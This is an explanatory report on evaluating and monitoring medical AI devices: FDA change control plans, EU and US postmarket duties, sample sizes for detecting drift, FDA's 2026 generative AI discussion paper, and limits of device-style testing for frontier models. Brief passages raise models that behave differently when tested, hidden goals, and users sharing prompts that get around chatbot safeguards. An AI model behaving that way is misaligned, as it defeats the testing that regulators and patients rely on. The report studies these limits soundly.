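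Relief may take time. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), notified bodies would first have to update their own procedures or their contracts with manufacturers. The proposal also isn't law yet. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

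The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after sale. If the manufacturer determined a change in advance and documented it at the first assessment, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification under the Act. The manufacturer still needs any notified body approval that the MDR requires.

### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers called the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain it, since companies with varying amounts of experience had obtained plans. Part of the reason may be that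 the guidance became final only in December 2024. Some companies may also rarely retrain their models, or may not know two years ahead what they will want to change.

The number of radiology AI devices with predetermined change control plans is rising but still small. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, found plans for 34 of the 870 radiology AI devices it counted, or about 4%. Of those 34 devices, 22 were cleared in 2025.

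Most of these plans are partly public, but the public summaries don't explain how the manufacturer will know when the model needs retraining. In Dabek and colleagues' sample, 72% of the public summaries covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and the arrangements for telling users. In the radiology preprint, no summary described continuous performance monitoring or a predefined level of drift that would trigger retraining. FDA may have these details in its confidential files, since it asks manufacturers about both.

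### What the law makes manufacturers report

A change control plan covers changes the manufacturer plans to make. For unintended problems, US law relies mainly on two sets of rules that apply to medical devices generally, including AI software.

Under the adverse event rules, a manufacturer must tell FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Under the recall rules, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell FDA within 10 working days. For software, a "recall" is often a patch or a letter warning users.

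These rules don't require anyone to measure whether a model is still accurate. FDA can require such measurement separately, through special controls, as a condition of premarket approval, or by ordering a surveillance study of certain moderate-risk and high-risk devices. When reviewing a change control plan, FDA asks whether the manufacturer has a plan to monitor real-world performance "and, if not, why is it not necessary?" A manufacturer can therefore go without monitoring if it gives a good reason why monitoring isn't needed.

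EU law asks manufacturers to look for problems instead of waiting to hear about them:

| Duty under the MDR | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|
| Surveillance plan | Sets out how it will collect and assess experience with the device, including complaints and published studies |
| Clinical follow-up | Keeps updating the clinical evidence, or justifies not doing so |
| Periodic safety update report | Summarises the findings, at least every two years for class IIa and every year for IIb and III |
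| Vigilance | Reports serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious public health threats |
| Trend reporting | Reports a significant rise in less serious incidents that could change the balance of benefit and risk |

Class I manufacturers write a simpler report when necessary. A manufacturer could measure sensitivity every year at a sample of hospitals as part of the clinical follow-up, but the MDR doesn't require this, and the manufacturer might offer a literature review and a customer survey instead.

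The Commission has proposed lightening these duties by making periodic reports less frequent and, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, extending the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 to 30 days. National governments broadly support the changes to surveillance, but according to the Council's progress report, several see gaps and worry about the combined effect. Their concern is reasonable for AI devices, because the same proposal would let manufacturers change their devices with less review. Less frequent reports and lighter review of changes could matter more than the longer deadline, since an extra 15 days makes little difference to a missed diagnosis that nobody notices for a year.

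### A missed diagnosis doesn't look like a malfunction

A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but a case of retinopathy that IDx-DR misses is harder to notice. The patient gets a normal result and goes home. If a test a year later finds the disease, the doctor may reasonably assume that it developed in the meantime.

Even a doctor who spots the error may have nothing to report. US rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications, including the claims on its label, or otherwise to perform as intended. IDx-DR missed about 13% of cases in its trial, so one more missed case is expected and may not count as a malfunction. A miss that led to serious injury could still be reportable, but somebody would have to connect the injury with a photograph taken months earlier. The EU's definition of an incident includes a deterioration in performance, which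 fits a declining model better, but a deterioration is a change in the error rate and can't be detected from a single patient.

FDA is aware of the gap. When a manufacturer asks for a change control plan, FDA asks how it will track misdiagnoses "that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event". But FDA puts this question only to manufacturers that ask for a plan, and about 95% of recent AI devices don't have one.

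How soon a hospital can find out whether a result was correct depends on the device. A radiologist reads every ContaCT scan anyway, so the hospital can compare alerts with radiologists' reports within days. But no doctor looks at the photographs of patients who test negative with IDx-DR, so the hospital would have to pay someone to check them.

### How many patients it takes to notice

Suppose a test's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, so that it now misses twice as many cases. A hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of confirmed disease cases it needs is approximately:

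n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Only people with the disease count towards the 69, so the number of people the hospital has to test depends on how common the disease is. Smaller declines take far more:

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Patients, if 20% have the disease | Patients, if 1% have it |
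|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 345 | 6,900 |
| 85% | 253 | 1,265 | 25,300 |
| 87% | 670 | 3,350 | 67,000 |

A clinic that screens 20 people every working day would take about 16 months to screen 6,900. During that time the software would miss about 14 of the 69 cases, instead of the 7 it would have missed before.

The calculation also assumes that the clinic learns whether each patient has the disease, but most clinics follow up only the patients who test positive. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease, and the software used to find 90 of them but now finds 80. The clinic sees 80 confirmed cases instead of 90, and can't tell whether the software got worse or the disease became slightly rarer.

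Rechecking a random sample of negative results would help detect a fall in sensitivity, but a small sample isn't enough. In IDx-DR's trial, 25 of the 581 negative results were missed cases, or about 9 in every 200. If sensitivity fell by ten percentage points, there would be about 15 in every 200. But the count varies by chance, so a hospital that rechecked 200 negatives and treated 15 or more missed cases as a warning would overlook the decline about half the time.

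Counting alerts is much easier because it requires no diagnosis, but it detects only some failures. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used where 1% of people have the disease, flags 108 people in every 1,000. If sensitivity drops to 80%, it flags 107, a difference nobody would notice. If specificity drops to 80%, it flags 207. A hospital that watches only the alert rate will therefore notice a large increase in false alarms but can overlook a rise in missed disease.

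### Adverse event reports and recalls

Unsurprisingly, then, AI devices generate few adverse event reports. Of the 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023, only 36 had any. Those 36 had 489 reports in total, describing 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Babic and colleagues, who matched reports to products differently, counted 943 reports for AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 and found that a few products accounted for nearly all of them.

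Many reports say little about the algorithm. In 2024 Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices and tried to judge whether the AI could have been involved:

| Judgement | Reports |
|---|---|
| Possibly related to the AI | 108 (25%) |
| Too little information to tell | 148 (34%) |
| Apparently unrelated | 173 (40%) |

A report about a mammography machine may concern a broken part rather than the software that reads the images. The 108 cases are also only possible AI problems. Reports can't provide an error rate, because nobody records how many times the device was used without trouble. A product with no reports might work well, be rarely used, or make errors its users can't see.

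Recalls give somewhat better evidence, since the manufacturer has accepted that something needs fixing. In 2025 Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices and found that 60 of them, about 6%, were affected by a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA's authorization, and recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation.

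Early recalls suggest that some faults were already there when FDA cleared the device, and that more testing might have found them. The link between recalls and missing validation also supports this, but it is only a correlation. Large companies accounted for most of the recalls, which may be because they have more customers to notice faults and more staff to handle them. A low recall rate is not reassuring either, because the manufacturer may never notice a gradual loss of accuracy.

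### What hospitals have found when they looked

The best-known case is again Epic's first sepsis model. Wong and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 US hospitals in the weeks before and after their first COVID-19 patients in 2020. Daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients had fallen by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off that April. The increase doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate, because the remaining patients were sicker and some of the alerts may have been right. But the extra alerts burdened staff either way, and a hospital could detect the increase just by counting alerts.

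Changes in a model's inputs can be hard to interpret. Kore and colleagues (2024) studied chest X-rays from a Toronto hospital around the start of the pandemic. The images changed measurably when COVID-19 arrived, but the model's overall accuracy score barely moved. A change in the patients therefore doesn't always lower accuracy, so monitoring accuracy alone can miss it. Kore and colleagues also found that their ability to detect a change depended heavily on how many images they had.

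Many hospitals don't check how well predictive models work on their own patients. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a single check before installation would have counted. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have evaluated their models. The survey covered predictive models in general, including many that FDA has never reviewed, for which local checks may be the only independent test.

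### FDA asks for advice

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and how to detect and respond to changes over time. Medical Device Network (2025) reports that comments were open until 1 December. The FDA acknowledged that manufacturers mostly evaluate these devices on old data or fixed benchmarks, and that such tests aren't designed to predict how a device behaves when conditions change.

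The American Hospital Association replied that FDA should concentrate monitoring on higher-risk devices and build on existing rules. According to 24x7, a trade magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment, the association also asked FDA to adapt adverse event reporting to problems such as unstable algorithms and differences between the training data and real patients. The association warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may not have the staff or technology to oversee AI, and suggested that detailed monitoring plans could help speed up clearance. FDA is also considering faster clearance in return for such plans for generative AI.

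Better report forms would help with the third of reports that Handley and colleagues couldn't interpret, but not with errors that nobody reports. Medical Device Network also describes a proposal by researchers in Dresden and Oxford to build a compulsory feedback tool into the software's interface. This has the same limit, because doctors can flag a wrong answer only after recognising that it is wrong.

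The association also wants FDA to leave exempt decision support software out of any new monitoring standards. This follows the law, since such software isn't a device. But a risk score could then reach patients without FDA review and stay in use without monitoring.

In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Institute, Coleman (2025) would also limit extra surveillance to AI devices whose output is unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, with ordinary safety rules for the rest. Focusing on harm makes sense because each check requires many patients. Unpredictability is a less reliable guide to which devices need surveillance, because a neural network that never changes gives the same answer to the same scan every time but can still lose accuracy when a hospital replaces its scanner.

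### Should the manufacturer or the hospital monitor?

Manufacturers have the stronger legal duty and are the only ones who can fix the model. They can also combine data from many customers, whereas a single clinic would need 16 months to notice that its software was missing twice as many cases. But they usually don't know what happened to the patients, and they have a commercial reason not to search thoroughly for faults.

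Hospitals have the patients' records and know when they have changed a scanner or a protocol. But many lack the staff to use this information, as the hospital association points out, and they can't inspect or retrain a proprietary model. The association represents hospitals, which have a financial interest in the argument because they might have to pay for monitoring.

Hospitals should supply confirmed diagnoses, and manufacturers should analyse them both together and site by site, because each analysis can detect declines that the other could miss. Suppose 20 hospitals of equal size use the same software, and sensitivity at one of them falls from 90% to 50% after a change of scanner. Sensitivity across all 20 falls only to 88%. The manufacturer would need nearly 1,500 confirmed cases to detect that from the pooled figures, whereas eight confirmed cases from the affected hospital would usually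 be enough. For a small decline that affects every site, pooling is the only realistic method.

EU law is moving towards dividing monitoring between manufacturers and hospitals. From August 2028, if the AI Act still applies directly to devices, hospitals will have to monitor high-risk systems according to the manufacturer's instructions and tell the manufacturer about risks. The quality of the monitoring will depend on those instructions. For example, asking hospitals to send the final diagnosis for 50 randomly chosen negative results each month could produce a usable estimate of how often negative results are wrong, while a general request to report problems would produce little useful information.

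In the US, no general rule makes hospitals share outcomes with manufacturers, so sharing depends on contracts or outside bodies. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares AI results with radiologists' reports from participating sites. This removes some of the manufacturer's control over the results and spares each hospital from building its own system. But the registry's standard is the radiologist's report, so if the radiologist and the software both miss a tumour, it counts as agreement.

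## How FDA proposes to test generative AI devices

IDx-DR can give only three answers, so its maker could compare each one with the readers' grade and count the mistakes. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, has too many possible questions and answers to list. On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on how it might test medical devices that use this technology.

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding. FDA states on its web page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. FDA asked 26 questions and took comments until 19 October.

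FDA could take years to set formal policy on generative AI devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but did not issue the key guidance until years later. In between, FDA made policy case by case. It accepted its first change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had provided for them. If FDA takes the same approach again, manufacturers may learn more from the first generative devices it authorizes than from the new discussion paper.

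### Why ordinary testing falls short

If a program asks a patient ten questions, each with five plausible answers, there are about 9.8 million possible conversations, even if the questions and the wording of each answer never change. Real patients also misspell words, change the subject and mention important symptoms late, so a manufacturer can test only a tiny fraction of what they might say.

The answers are also hard to score. Two good doctors may advise the same patient differently, and a generative model may change its advice when someone asks the same question again. It can make mistakes that sensitivity and specificity don't measure. In its account of FDA's concerns, Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate, gives the example of software that is meant to summarise a consultation but adds a diagnosis nobody discussed.

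FDA took these problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, in November 2024. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, members debated whether FDA, the manufacturers or the health systems should be accountable for generative devices. Some questioned whether FDA should be involved, since it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin, an informatics professor at the University at Buffalo, warned that software with a human manner seems intelligent whether or not it is.

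Outside groups disagreed too. The manufacturers' association AdvaMed thought FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted FDA to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices, including "AI therapists". In its summary for that meeting, FDA described products that have "unbounded outputs" and rely on foundation models. Those models may not be medical devices themselves, and their developers expect to change them rapidly.

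FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to testing generative AI devices, which it takes from medical training. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so medical schools and licensing bodies test a sample of knowledge and judgement, supervise new doctors and reassess them later.

### The risk grid

How much testing a device needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes four levels of independence:

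- non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score;
- action-directing information, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care;
- action under a clinician's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The consequences of a wrong output range from limited to severe. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Telling a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Among programs that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

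FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would make no difference. It would look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can gradually turn into instructions for the patient. It would also count unnecessary alarms as harm, so sending everyone to hospital would not count as safe.

The same output may carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati. A function that only reports a measurement can still be risky if users cannot tell whether the measurement is right.

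Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the main risk-management standard for devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Independence stands in for probability, because less oversight means more errors reach the patient. But how much oversight helps depends on how many errors the overseers catch. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw a biased model's predictions did worse than they had unaided. A supervised program that is often wrong could therefore do more harm than an autonomous one that is rarely wrong.

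FDA hasn't finished the grid. Covington notes that the grid doesn't specify how much evidence each region requires, how the regions relate to device classes I, II and III, or which generative functions are devices.

### Ten benchmark elements

Manufacturers would begin testing with benchmarks, which are defined tests and datasets they can use repeatedly without involving patients. FDA groups what benchmarks should measure into ten elements, and each manufacturer would use those that suit its device. The tenth element applies only to agents, which carry out multi-step tasks or use other programs on their own.

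| Area | Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the device tells a worsening patient to get help; false reassurance; needless alarms |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to drifting off task; excessive refusals also fail |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
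| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Good follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, automation bias |
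| Generalisability | Consistency | Stable answers when questions are repeated, reworded or reordered |
| Generalisability | Patient groups | Performance across demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels |
| Agents | Acting safely | Noticing tool errors; human checkpoints before irreversible steps |

To test the first element, a manufacturer might simulate a patient who asks about a rash and mentions in the fourth message that his tongue is swelling. The score would depend on how quickly the device tells him to call an ambulance.

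The manufacturer would test the finished product, with its instructions, safeguards and interface, because these can change how the underlying model behaves. A foundation model's high score on a medical exam would therefore be weak evidence about a device built on it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that the manufacturer would set the scope, methods, scoring rules, expert judges and pass marks in advance.

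FDA acknowledges that a foundation model may have seen a published benchmark's questions and answers during training, in which case a high score measures memory. FDA asks whether independent organisations could hold secret test sets, which would reduce this risk.

Someone also has to grade thousands of free-text answers. FDA wants graders who are independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, and it appears willing to accept another language model as a grader if it is equally independent. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device companies, has long argued for using models as graders. It suggests having people grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and using those grades to train a model that grades the rest. That would save a lot of money, but a grading model from a different company can still make the same errors as the model it grades. If both learned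 from the same outdated guideline, the grader would mark outdated advice as correct.

The comparison with doctors also has limits. A person who can answer a specialist's exam question can nearly always answer it when the facts are reordered, but a language model may fail to. FDA's consistency element covers this difference. It's less clear how a benchmark would deal with a model that detects it is being tested and behaves differently in use.

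### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Because benchmarks may not predict how a device performs with real users, FDA would add a stage it calls clinical confirmation. It lists five forms, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure:

1. In retrospective evaluation, the manufacturer runs the device on stored information from real patients.
2. In shadow deployment, the device runs during real care, but the staff don't see its output.
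3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians grade the device's output on real cases.
5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, the manufacturer follows new patients.

FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. But the order is a poor guide to choosing a cheaper form, because the choice depends on what the device does. Retrospective evaluation suits a program that drafts radiology reports, since the scan stays the same whatever the program writes. It suits a conversational program much less well, because an old transcript contains the patient's answers to a nurse's questions. If the program would have asked something else, nobody knows how the patient would have replied. Shadow deployment has the same problem, because the patient never sees the software's questions. Actors can answer the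 program's questions, so they may provide better evidence for chatbots than either method.

The manufacturer also needs something to compare the device with. For questions with no single right answer, FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a "median clinician in practice". The panel is usually the harder standard to meet. FDA also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with what patients would otherwise get, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. That comparison would make it easier to approve a mediocre device for people who have no doctor.

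Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Device makers already have to verify that a product meets its specifications and validate that it meets users' needs. Lenz's more serious criticism is that FDA doesn't discuss how to write specifications for a product whose output varies. For example, a pass mark of 95% for "recognising emergencies" means little until someone decides which situations count as emergencies.

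### Two devices on the grid

Since FDA hasn't matched evidence to positions on the grid, the right-hand columns below are only a plausible reading of the paper. One device is a chatbot that advises patients on itchy rashes. The other is an agent that reads a stroke patient's record and orders a clot-dissolving drug without waiting for a doctor.

| | Rash chatbot | Stroke agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Directs the patient's action | Fully autonomous |
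| Consequence of an error | Usually limited | Severe, because the drug can cause fatal bleeding |
| Most important benchmarks | Emergencies, scope, communication, patient groups | All ten, especially calculation and acting safely |
| Clinical confirmation | Actors, then clinicians grading real cases | Shadow deployment, then a prospective study |

The rash chatbot's main danger is that it could miss a rare, serious allergic reaction. If it detects the emergency in all of 300 varied test conversations, the manufacturer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such cases (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, so clinicians should also grade some real cases.

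For the stroke agent, one wrong order in 100 would be far too many. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 patients with no wrong orders. Shadow deployment could supply many of these patients safely, since the orders would never reach the pharmacy. It couldn't show whether patients recover better when the agent acts sooner, so the manufacturer would still need a prospective study.

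The agent also shows a tension in FDA's scheme. FDA would test whether agents stop for a human before an irreversible step. Giving the drug is irreversible, so an agent that passed would have to wait for a doctor and would no longer be fully autonomous.

### What happens to explanation

None of the ten elements requires a device to give reasons for its output, so a manufacturer could do well on all of them with a model that nobody understands. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that with generative models people are moving past the point where they can "really see completely under the hood".

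Competence testing therefore replaces explanation as evidence that a device works. But FDA may still treat a function as riskier, and place it higher on the grid, if users can't tell whether its output is right. FDA would have good reason to doubt a manufacturer's claim that its chatbot belongs lower on the grid because it cites a source for everything. In the experiment described earlier, physicians were far less likely to resist wrong advice when it came with a citation. The manufacturer should have to show that users of its product catch errors.

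Reporting uncertainty may help users more than giving reasons, and it is easier to score. If a device assigns 90% confidence to each of 200 answers, about 180 should be correct. If only 140 are, the device is overconfident, and the manufacturer can establish this without knowing how the model produced the answers.

The paper also doesn't change the exemption from FDA review for decision support software. To qualify, a generative product must still let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations. A product that goes through FDA review might be able to satisfy the agency with test results.

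### Has FDA already cleared a generative device?

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device. But Innolitics cites UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as an example of a cleared language model function.

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The company's 510(k) summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, explains how it works. A doctor sets the starting dose, the maximum dose, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting doses. The patient reports readings, meals, doses and symptoms by typing or talking to the app. The software calculates the next dose "based solely on a treatment protocol defined by the prescribing healthcare provider". FDA classified UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, and the predicate was another insulin calculator, d-Nav.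 The summary's description of the device mentions voice, chat and a "Conversation Service", but not a language model.

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that FDA had cleared what the company describes as the first software device with patient-facing language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* assumes that the announcement refers to the December clearance, and describes the product as a conversational interface built around the doctor's protocol. A patent it examined also puts the dosing logic in a clinical algorithm rather than the language model.

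The two claims are compatible if "generative AI device" means a device whose medical advice comes from a generative model. According to the public record, UpDoc's model collects information and passes on instructions, while a fixed rule calculates the dose. The spokesperson probably meant something like this, although the published reply doesn't define the term.

The conversation still affects safety. If the app records a blood sugar reading of 90 as 190, even a good rule could raise the dose for a patient who doesn't need more insulin. UpDoc limits how much the dose can change at once. If the patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, it also locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Like ContaCT, UpDoc combines a part that is hard to follow with a rule that a doctor can check, though in UpDoc's case the doctor also chose the rule.

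### When another company owns the model

Many device makers will build on foundation models they didn't train and can't inspect. To address this, FDA suggests a voluntary foundation model master file. The model's developer would send FDA confidential information about the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups and its safeguards. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. They would still have to prove that their own devices work, because the file wouldn't authorize the model for any use.

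In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to a drug company buying gel capsules from a supplier that can tell FDA what is in them without telling the drug company. But capsule makers depend on drug companies for business, while medical devices are probably a small part of a large AI developer's business. FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files worthwhile. Device makers could give developers a reason to file by choosing suppliers that do, if they have a choice.

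The developer may also change the model after FDA has cleared the device. A change control plan covers changes the manufacturer intends to make, but the manufacturer may not know about the developer's changes. FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could address this. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate advance notice and the right to stay on a fixed version, and proposes running a test set every night to catch unannounced changes.

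Testing a device nightly on simulated patients is much faster than waiting for results from real ones. If a device handled 950 of 1,000 simulated conversations correctly one night and 920 the next, the drop would be unlikely to be chance, and the manufacturer would know by morning. A clinic relying on confirmed diagnoses could need more than a year to notice a larger decline. However, the nightly test always uses the same simulated patients, so it can't detect changes in the real ones.

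### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

FDA is also considering "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" if the manufacturer does more monitoring. It describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks at set times and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift in the patients, data or model. It also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this, and how to evaluate those systems.

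Innolitics considers this trade of premarket testing for later monitoring the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, and that the company has to pay for the study before it has any revenue, whereas monitoring continues as the model and its users change and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz says FDA has offered a similar trade before, in guidance on PMA and De Novo decisions, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz also thinks FDA may need new legal powers to carry out the monitoring proposals.

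Monitoring may work better for chatbots than for most of the devices in the last section. A doctor reading a transcript can see at once that the program ignored a swollen tongue, whereas nobody can tell from IDx-DR's output that it missed a case. That makes the trade reasonable for something like the rash chatbot, provided FDA can enforce the manufacturer's promise to monitor. The trade makes little sense for the stroke agent, because the first sign of a problem could be a patient's death.

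According to MedTech Dive, FDA is already running a pilot programme called TEMPO that lets companies collect real-world data without first getting premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### The comments

FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

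The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, health systems and foundation model providers, supports the grid. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks FDA to use the grid to manage risk and set evidence requirements, not as a new way to classify devices. It also asks for objective criteria with worked examples. Without these, two companies could put similar products in different places on the grid, and a small difference in wording could lead to a large difference in cost. Companies would then design products around the grid's boundaries instead of the actual risks.

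The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks suggests human-like ability. It would rather test the tasks a device is meant to perform. The difference may be small in practice, since FDA would choose the elements according to each device's intended use. But the Chamber has a point about labelling, because a doctor who reads that a device is "competent" may trust it with tasks that nobody tested.

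It also argues that FDA shouldn't assume a product is riskier just because patients use it. A tool that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is quite different from one that changes a dose today. That is true, but FDA's concern is that patients often can't check what they are told, which matters most for products like the dose-changing tool.

Patients, doctors and industry had already disagreed about monitoring the year before, when FDA asked about AI devices in general. Healthcare Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices reach the market, medical groups said manufacturers should do that reporting, and device companies wanted FDA to rely on its existing rules. The hospital association's worry about small and rural hospitals applies more strongly to generative devices, because someone would have to read the transcripts.

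In interviews with MedTech Dive, the head of UpDoc praised the new discussion paper, while the head of Aidoc, which is developing software that drafts radiology reports, called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, welcomed the paper's emphasis on monitoring because current standards "are still looser than they should be". Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The paper wouldn't provide that, because FDA regulates products by their intended use. A general chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it for medical purposes would generally remain outside the scheme, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

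## Where frontier models break the assumptions of device testing

General chatbots mostly fall outside FDA's scheme, but governments and customers still want to know whether the models behind them are safe. This is especially true of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Device testing is an obvious source of methods because it doesn't require anyone to understand how an algorithm works. But a trial like IDx-DR's depends on five assumptions, none of which fully holds for a frontier model.

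| Assumption | IDx-DR | Frontier model | Narrower claim that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated intended use | One disease, in adults with diabetes | Fails: people use it for almost anything | One product, or one named danger |
| A known population of inputs | Photographs from one type of camera | Holds in part: ordinary use, but not attacks or new uses | The traffic of one product |
| A reference standard | Expert readers' grades | Holds in part: exists for proofs and code, but not for hidden goals | Results that people can check |
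| The same behaviour when tested | Yes | Unsafe to assume | Limits enforced outside the model |
| Harms frequent enough to measure | 25 missed cases among 198 | Fails for the rarest and worst harms | Common harms |

### Intended use, inputs and right answers

The developer of a frontier model has no statement of intended use to design a trial around. A usage policy doesn't replace one, because it mainly lists prohibited uses.

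An auditor can restore the assumption by testing a smaller claim. Nobody can test the claim "this model is safe", but UpDoc could test whether the model in its insulin app records blood sugar readings correctly. An auditor could also test a claim about a single danger in any setting, such as that the model gives a beginner no real help in making a chemical weapon. Each result covers only the claim tested, so the insulin test would provide no evidence about how well the same model writes code.

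Developers know a good deal about ordinary inputs because they have records of real conversations. They know much less about attackers or about what people will try next year. Many people search for prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards and share what they find, whereas patients with diabetes don't search for photographs that will fool IDx-DR.

The reference standard depends on the task. A computer can check a mathematical proof, which gives auditors a firmer standard than most of medicine has. For harmful text, someone has to decide what counts as harmful, and Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge produces a higher failure rate from the same model. There is no standard for testing the claim that a model has no hidden goals, unless researchers plant a goal themselves.

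### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

*CORE-RL* (2026) gives the formula for any confidence level, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds back to 1934. For 1,000 trials the bound is 0.299%. The last column below shows how many failures a day each bound allows if people use the model a billion times a day.

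| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 1,000 |

A single failure would raise the last requirement from about 3 million trials to 4.7 million. A large company could probably run 3 million short conversations, but 3 million agent tasks lasting several hours each would be much harder to run.

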